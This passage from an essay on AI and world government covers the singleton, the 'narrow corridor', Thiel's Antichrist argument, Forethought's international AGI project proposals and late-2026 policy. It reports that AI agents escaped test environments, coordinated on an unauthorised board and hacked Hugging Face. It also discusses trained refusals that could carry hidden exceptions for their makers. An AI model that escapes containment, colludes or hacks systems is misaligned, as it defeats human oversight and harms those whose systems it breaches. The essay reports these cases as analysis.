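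One speaker in *A Brief Chat on World Government* fears a similar but much larger process, in which whoever is best at turning other values into money outcompetes everyone else. In Bostrom's story, minds give up music and friendship for endless work, and a world authority could restore choices that competition had taken from them. This is probably the best argument that such an authority could *increase* freedom. But the closing law also restrains the shopkeeper who likes working on Sundays, and a worldwide law would leave that shopkeeper nowhere else to move.

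### The narrow corridor

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that liberty survives where the state and society are roughly in balance. A state that is too weak, which they call an "absent Leviathan", can't keep order or protect anyone's rights, while one that is too strong, a "despotic Leviathan", oppresses the people it should serve. The state and society both keep trying to gain power, so a country stays in the corridor between these extremes only if each grows stronger to match the other.

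In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue that AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. Part of the danger from the state is that it could enforce every law perfectly. Many laws are tolerable only because officials ignore small offences. Human drivers, for example, often roll slowly through a stop sign when the junction is empty. Tesla's self-driving software learned this habit from them, and in 2022 the American road safety agency made the company recall it. Bullock and colleagues note that holding human drivers to the same standard would seem draconian. They also see a possible benefit, because perfect enforcement would expose badly written laws and might force legislators to fix them.

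AI could also weaken the state. People could use it to build financial arrangements that no official understands, or to invent convincing false identities. Organisations with thousands of AI agents might work so much better than governments that people stop relying on governments. If nobody could hold those organisations to account, they might become despotic themselves.

Society has been able to balance the power of governments partly because governments have needed people. Bullock and colleagues cite research suggesting that factory work made democracy more likely, because it made mass protest easier to organise and more damaging for governments to suppress. If AI agents did most of the work, a general strike would lose much of its force. If they also staffed the police, they would refuse to fire on a crowd only if someone had designed them to.

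More capable AI could also make officials fairer. An automated American tax system has picked out many poor working families for audits, disproportionately affecting Black single mothers, partly because the families' returns were simple enough for crude software to check. Bullock and colleagues think better AI could consider people's circumstances and also examine the complicated returns of the rich.

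They are writing about individual countries, and a world authority would have more trouble staying in the corridor. The right balance depends on a society's history, culture and economy, so powers that barely keep order in one place could be despotic in another. If a single country leaves the corridor, its people can still see an alternative in the countries that remain inside. But having no world authority is not automatically safer, since AI-powered companies and armies could overwhelm small states one at a time.

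### Weighing tyranny against extinction

Stuart Armstrong's *Singleton*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, tries to compare the two dangers. He thinks a single world government would reduce most of the large risks to humanity, such as nuclear war and pandemics. The exception is a stable worldwide tyranny, which might not kill everyone but could permanently ruin humanity's prospects. He would accept a world government only if it were at least as good as any developed democracy today.

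A world government is worth having if the fall in extinction risk is greater than the rise in the risk of tyranny multiplied by how bad tyranny is compared with extinction. By Caplan's guesses, the risk of a thousand-year tyranny might rise by about 25 percentage points if all countries became one. If such a tyranny were as bad as extinction, a world government would have to cut extinction risk by more than 25 points. If it were a fifth as bad, the cut would have to be more than 5 points. Some people would consider a cruel and permanent tyranny worse than extinction, and they would require a larger cut than 25 points.

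Armstrong gives reasons to think tyranny is less likely than Caplan's figure suggests. He concludes from an informal look at history that dictatorships are not very stable and that governments are unlikely to get much worse after their first few generations of leaders. He adds that Britain installed huge numbers of security cameras without becoming a dictatorship. However, he considers these conclusions weak. The Soviet bloc might not have collapsed if its people had had nowhere to flee, and there is no good historical example of a large, modern democracy cut off from the world. The dictators he considers also grew old, which AI systems need not do.

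The benefits are uncertain too. A commenter on the essay doubts that a world government would end war, since conflicts between countries could become civil wars. If so, extinction risk might fall by less than Armstrong hopes.

He also warns that, although it is fairly easy to argue that an open world government would be safer than a secretive one, this doesn't show that either is worth having. Suppose a world government would cut extinction risk by 5 percentage points, and tyranny is as bad as extinction. If openness lowered the added risk of tyranny from 20 points to 10, the government would be much safer but still a bad idea.

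### Thiel and the fear of Armageddon

Thiel campaigns publicly against regulating AI by appealing to the fear of world government. He uses the language of Christian prophecy, in which the Antichrist is a tyrant who rules the world before its end, but his main argument doesn't require the theology. In the interview with the Hoover Institution, he observes that two novelists writing around 1900 never explained how such a tyrant could persuade everyone to submit. He thinks the atomic bomb made an explanation possible, because people who are frightened enough of destruction will accept a power they would otherwise refuse. He therefore expects a future tyrant to talk about Armageddon all the time and promise "peace and safety".

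He then applies this to AI, arguing that a government would have to monitor every keystroke everywhere to stop anyone from building a dangerous system. No outside power could check such a state, which he compares to an East Germany with no escape. He agrees that new technologies are dangerous but thinks it is even more dangerous to stop developing them, because people in an economy that doesn't grow will fight over what there is and turn to authoritarian leaders. *EA as Antichrist*, an analysis of his views on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes two further premises to him: that AI will not be all that transformative, and that it is the only likely source of technological growth in the near future.

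*The Pope and the Antichrist*, a First Things piece by Thiel and Sam Wolfe, develops the religious side of the argument. That autumn, Thiel told audiences in Nashville that Barack Obama and the pope were using AI's unpopularity to make themselves popular, according to *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026).

Thiel is right that frightened people give governments powers that are hard to take back, as Hammond's account of America after 2001 also suggests. But he also says people should worry much more about a world state than about Armageddon, because nobody worries about a world state. If nobody did, that would be a reason to pay the danger more attention, but it wouldn't show that the danger is greater than Armageddon. And some people have worried about it. Bostrom, whom Thiel presents as an advocate of world government, listed the disadvantages of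 a singleton in 2005, and Caplan's chapter on totalitarianism appeared in a book that Bostrom co-edited.

Thiel's argument also needs more support for the step from regulation to a world state. Armstrong recommends testing claims about slippery slopes by looking for countries that stopped partway down and asking why. International rules have stopped partway too. The Montreal Protocol has bound nearly every government for decades without turning into a world government, and the International Atomic Energy Agency still cannot force a country to disarm. Some proposals to slow AI come from the industry rather than from governments. Tuddenham notes that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on the industry in September 2026 to deliberately slow the growth of AI's abilities, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly supported him. Thiel's argument is stronger against a permanent ban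 on software that anyone could run at home, since enforcing that ban might require watching everyone.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, observes that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate his businesses, which include the surveillance company Palantir. This resemblance is a reason for suspicion but doesn't refute Thiel. Lichtenberg's better objection is that the theory prevents debate. Thiel has called some AI safety campaigners "legionnaires" of the Antichrist, and if they are, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular rule is well designed.

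Thiel also needs a power strong enough to hold back a world state, and he gives that role to the United States. He calls it the "katechon", a biblical term for a force that restrains the Antichrist. The theologian Wolfgang Palaver, in *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!* (2025), rejects the idea that Christians need such a political power to protect them. According to The UnPopulist's *Peter Thiel Looks Everywhere for the Antichrist Except the Mirror*, Thiel concedes that anything too weak to become the Antichrist probably wouldn't be much use as a katechon, and that America is the natural candidate for both roles.

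## How such an authority might arise, and how it might be limited

The United States could end up ruling the world without intending to, if an American AI project got far enough ahead of everyone else. States could also create a world authority deliberately by handing their powers to it, or one country could grow much faster than the rest and conquer them. Assadi describes these last two routes and expects a real case would probably mix consent with force.

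### Transfer and conquest

Governments could gradually transfer powers to international bodies. Assadi notes that very different countries now have similar rules on human cloning. He also cites Hanson's suggestion that national elites might slowly merge into one global elite that acts as a kind of world government.

The push could also come from a movement that doesn't exist yet. Islam had not yet begun in 600 AD, but it soon united the Middle East and North Africa. Anyone asking in 600 which state might one day rule both regions would have compared the Byzantine and Persian empires.

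It is easier to imagine nearly every country joining voluntarily than every country doing so. The members would have to leave the holdouts alone or force them to join. Leaving them alone would be a serious gap for an authority over AI agents, since even one country outside it could host the agents that the members had banned.

Conquest requires a large advantage. Industrialisation took Britain from about 1% of the world economy to about 15%. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take China or the United States from about 15% today to something like 95%. How long that takes depends on the gap in growth rates. If the rest of the world grows 3% a year, the times are roughly these:

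| Leading country's growth per year | Time to go from 15% to 95% of the world economy |
|---|---|
| 5% | 243 years |
| 30% | 20 years |
| 100% | 7 years |

Other countries would probably copy the leader's methods long before 243 years had passed, but they might not manage it in seven. Several countries could also speed up at about the same time, which would leave the balance of power much as it was. Even a country with 95% of the world economy might not be able to subdue one with nuclear weapons. But if only one country had a reliable defence against nuclear missiles, it might be able to conquer others without any economic lead.

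### A project that becomes a government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how a world authority could arise without anyone having chosen one. Forethought is a research organisation, and it presents the note as unfinished work. The argument assumes that developers can make an AGI do what they intend:

1. Whoever builds the first AGI must decide what it will obey. The obvious choice is to write it a constitution and give the project's governing board the last word when the constitution is unclear or needs changing.
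2. The board therefore controls the AGI and the more capable systems that come after it.
3. If the AGI speeds up AI research enormously, which Forethought calls an intelligence explosion, the project soon has superintelligence while everyone else is far behind.
4. The project could then automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence.
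5. From then on, the board decides what happens to everybody. It could give power back, for example by publishing the model, but only if it wanted to.

This could happen without anyone wanting to rule the world. AI companies already decide what their products will obey, and the project's board would be doing the same. The project would then be a singleton, but not yet a world government in Weber's sense, because it would have unrivalled force without any accepted right to use it.

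Forethought thinks this depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and how little the project needs from outsiders. It also depends on who runs the project.

| Who builds the first AGI | Who could block it |
|---|---|
| A private company | Its own government, which can monitor the company and take it over |
| One government | Other countries, by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips until they get a copy of the model |
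| A coalition of governments | Fewer and weaker outsiders, especially if the coalition includes every country that is essential for making chips |

Forethought recommends a coalition, which is also the hardest of these for outsiders to block. Following its advice would therefore mean less protection from outside, but the coalition's members could restrain one another.

It is unclear whether the American lead is large enough for this. In September 2026 President Trump said that the United States was at least a year ahead of China, and perhaps two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Such a lead matters little if AI improves steadily, but it could be decisive if most of the improvement happens within a few months.

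The assumption that the AGI will obey is also doubtful. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) recounts how OpenAI agents broke out of their test environments, coordinated on an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A project with agents like these might gain an overwhelming lead and then lose it to the agents.

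### Forethought's advice

Forethought's recommendations are tentative. It argues only that the danger of an accidental world government makes them more attractive, and it leaves many other considerations aside.

Forethought would rather have governments run the project than a company. A company's AGI might obey the chief executive, who would then be close to a dictator. Even if the board kept control, power would belong to the largest shareholders. It also expects that a government would eventually take over a private project, but hastily and without involving other countries.

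It favors several governments over one, because the others could resist if one became authoritarian. It favors a coalition of democracies over one that includes every country, mainly because the United States would be unlikely to give up so much power. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

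The rest of the advice is to make the arrangement temporary, use fixed, weighted votes, and give outsiders large benefits and credible guarantees of their independence. Countries that expected to live under someone else's world government might steal the model, take shortcuts on safety to catch up, or attack the project.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns this into a draft treaty for a project modelled on Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States would found the project with Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban training the most advanced models outside it.

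| Who holds the shares | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries that agree not to train such models themselves | 10% |
| Later investors, including companies | 23% |

Votes are proportional to shares, though companies get no votes. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Changing what the AGI obeys would take two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders, so any four founders could block it. The founders together hold 67% of the votes, just over two-thirds, so they would never need anyone else's consent.

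Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that this imbalance is deliberate. If America's partners can influence only a few major decisions, the United States is more likely to agree and the project is less likely to get stuck.

### Voters who can copy themselves

Most democracies give each citizen one vote, which works partly because nobody can produce a million new adult citizens in a month. A country of digital citizens could do this by copying them. If three such countries with 50, 30 and 20 million citizens shared a government, the smallest could make enough copies to outvote the other two combined.

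| Times the smallest country has doubled | Its citizens | Its share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 million | 20% |
| 1 | 40 million | 33% |
| 2 | 80 million | 50% |
| 3 | 160 million | 67% |
| 5 | 640 million | 89% |

After its population doubles three times, the smallest country can pass any law that needs two-thirds of the vote. This is similar to the flooding problem, but with votes instead of messages. The other countries could protect themselves by copying their own citizens just as fast, but then all three would be using their computers to run extra voters.

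Giving each country one vote would prevent this, but Forethought objects that about 100 small countries would each get at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. It therefore recommends weighting votes by size or investment and then keeping the weights fixed. If the three countries' shares stayed at 50%, 30% and 20%, the smallest would gain nothing by copying.

Fixed shares become unfair if the new citizens matter morally. After five doublings, a citizen of the smallest country would have one thirty-second of the voting power of a citizen of the largest. Forethought acknowledges this tension but does not resolve it. Fixed shares also don't prevent the same race inside each country, where the faction that copied itself fastest could take over that country's votes.

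Another solution would be for all copies of a person to share one vote. This would work for exact copies but would be much harder to apply to a new mind made from parts of several old ones. People could also disguise copies as new minds.

### Whether an end date would hold

The draft treaty calls for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat replaced its 1964 interim arrangement with a permanent one in 1973, and the United States accepted less voting power. But communications satellites did not enable the Americans to overpower the other members. An AGI project might be able to automate the economy and build an army well before the five years were up. Agreeing to the treaty's deadline would then be the kind of promise that Fearon thought rising powers could not make credibly.

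Forethought would back up the promise with hardware. The project would spread its data centres among the founders, with half in the United States, and give every founding government access to switches that could shut them down. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the model and divide it into parts, so that unlocking it would require at least six founders.

These measures are strongest at the beginning. The founders have to unlock the model to use it, and whoever controls the machines it runs on may then be able to copy it. A superintelligent system could also help the United States build new data centres without switches, or train a replacement that no other founder had a part of. Once hospitals and power stations depended on the project, shutting it down would hurt everyone, so a threat to do so would be less believable.

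An end date can therefore bind an authority only while others can still stop it, which is a reason to negotiate the permanent arrangement before the project gets a decisive lead. For example, a proposal in Forethought's series would have the United States pause its most advanced AI development for a month once AI passed agreed thresholds, and call other countries together to draft treaties, though it is unclear who would make the United States pause.

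### The consent of everyone else

The nine founding countries have about 760 million people, roughly 9% of the world's population. Forethought admits that this is unjust to everyone else, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to stop a single country from making all the decisions.

Its argument for leaving people out is partly mathematical. Going from one ruler to a hundred million voters multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while going from several hundred million to eight billion multiplies it by only ten or so. If the aim is to represent many different moral views, most of the gain comes from the first expansion. But people also want a vote to protect themselves, and a voter in Canada doesn't protect someone in Nigeria.

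Nine countries don't need the world's permission to regulate their own companies or build satellites. But if their project came to govern everybody, most of its subjects would never have agreed to it. The shares and cheap AI services that outsiders received would improve their lives, but would not mean they had consented. In Pettit's terms, they would be in Nora's position, treated well by a power they could not refuse.

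Outsiders could vote on the permanent arrangement when the interim one ended. Their vote would count as consent only if they could refuse and still manage reasonably well. Rhode Island joined the American union under threat of a trade cut-off, and a country that depended on the project for its medicine and defence would face much more pressure.

### A body with a short list of powers

A narrower authority might deal with only a few dangers, such as AI systems that help people make biological weapons or agents that copy themselves onto stolen computers. It would leave taxes, schools and most uses of AI to national governments. It could not stop the slow competition that worries Bostrom, but it would do less damage than a broader one if it failed or abused its power.

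In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Foreign Affairs article, Trager (2026) sees little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI while China and the United States distrust each other. He proposes an international body that would set standards for AI, partly modelled on the boards that set them for global finance. It would have much less power than the Atomic Development Authority of the Baruch Plan.

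A short list can grow, however. The American constitution lets Congress regulate trade "among the several States". In 1942 the Supreme Court accepted that this covered wheat a farmer grew to feed his own animals, because many farmers doing the same would affect the national market. Officials could apply the same reasoning to AI, because almost anything an agent does could affect some other country. If they controlled the list of AI dangers, they would always be able to find another to add.

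Governments could require every member's consent to add a danger to the list, and make each entry expire unless members renewed it. But a unanimity rule lets a single member block a proposal, as Rhode Island did with the import duty that Congress proposed in 1781. A new danger from AI might cause harm before every member had agreed to list it.

Limits on what the body is able to do would probably last longer than limits on what it is allowed to do. A tyrant would gain little from an agency that can only refuse permission for very large training runs, but one that can switch off any chip in the world could be used for almost anything, whatever its charter said.

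### Courts, and rules inside the AI

A court can order a government to stop, but it relies on others to enforce the order. Governments usually obey independent courts because officials and soldiers would refuse to help a leader who openly defied one. An authority staffed by AI agents would have few such people, but its designers could train the agents to refuse any order that a court had ruled illegal.

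The same method could build other constitutional limits into the AI, so that it refuses to cancel an election, spy on judges or act after the authority's end date. Such an AI could protect these limits better than a human official, who might give in to threats against their family. But its refusals would be only as reliable as its training, and whoever trained it might have secretly taught it to make an exception for them. Outsiders would need to inspect the training as well as the finished system.

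Someone must also be able to change the rules, or the founders' mistakes will be locked in forever. But if a simple majority can change them, the limits protect nobody from that majority. Forethought's rule of two-thirds plus six founders falls in between. A compulsory delay of several years between a vote and its effect might help by preventing a temporary majority from using its power immediately, though it would slow the correction of a dangerous mistake.

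Several members could each train their own AI instead of sharing one, and major actions could require all the systems to agree. This would add some protection, but it would work poorly if the systems were copies of one model.

### Where politics stands in December 2026

No institution today is close to being a world authority over AI. The European Union is the nearest thing to an international regulator, because its AI Act allows fines for violations by companies that sell AI in any of its 27 countries.

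The United Nations has a scientific panel that assesses evidence and a Global Dialogue in which governments discuss AI, but neither can compel anyone. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the next opportunity to strengthen them is a review in 2027 or 2028. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States and China can each veto them. On 23 September, the Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios warned the meeting that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

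In November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). At a summit in Barbados, he asked governments to begin discussions, dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports. He leaves office at the end of December.

A smaller group has promised more. Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) on 9 November. The developers among them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to have ways of shutting down their models, even during training. The signatories also promised to share information about serious incidents. Neither the United States nor China was among these first signatories, and the French safety group CeSIA says the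 declaration lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). President Macron wants to make market access conditional on accepting the declaration's principles, which could give it some force, much as trade restrictions did for the Montreal Protocol.

The US and China, the two leading AI powers, have agreed on much less. They are setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents and plan to exchange methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump and Xi also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement after their talks included this. Trump says he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

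Federal AI policy in the United States is still mostly voluntary. In September, the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord with Trump that relies on measures such as safety audits, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Some states have binding laws. According to Tam's *United States*, California already requires large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028.

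Three bills in Congress would create a federal regulator with power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Bill | Who would test the models | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse approval, which a company would need before release |
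| SAFE AI Act (a draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Enforce safety standards, block release and limit how fast AI abilities grow |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest bill, but most of it would not take effect for 18 months. A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, rejects a ban. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he has suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies may use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

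Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

None of these bills would give anyone authority over China's AI companies or over agents running on computers abroad. But because so many of the leading developers are American, a regulator in Washington that could limit their pace would have more control over advanced AI than any UN body has. It would also have evaluators inside the companies and a legal way to stop development, making it easier for the government to take over a project close to building AGI. If the United States took over such a project alone, Forethought's draft treaty would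 have come too late.
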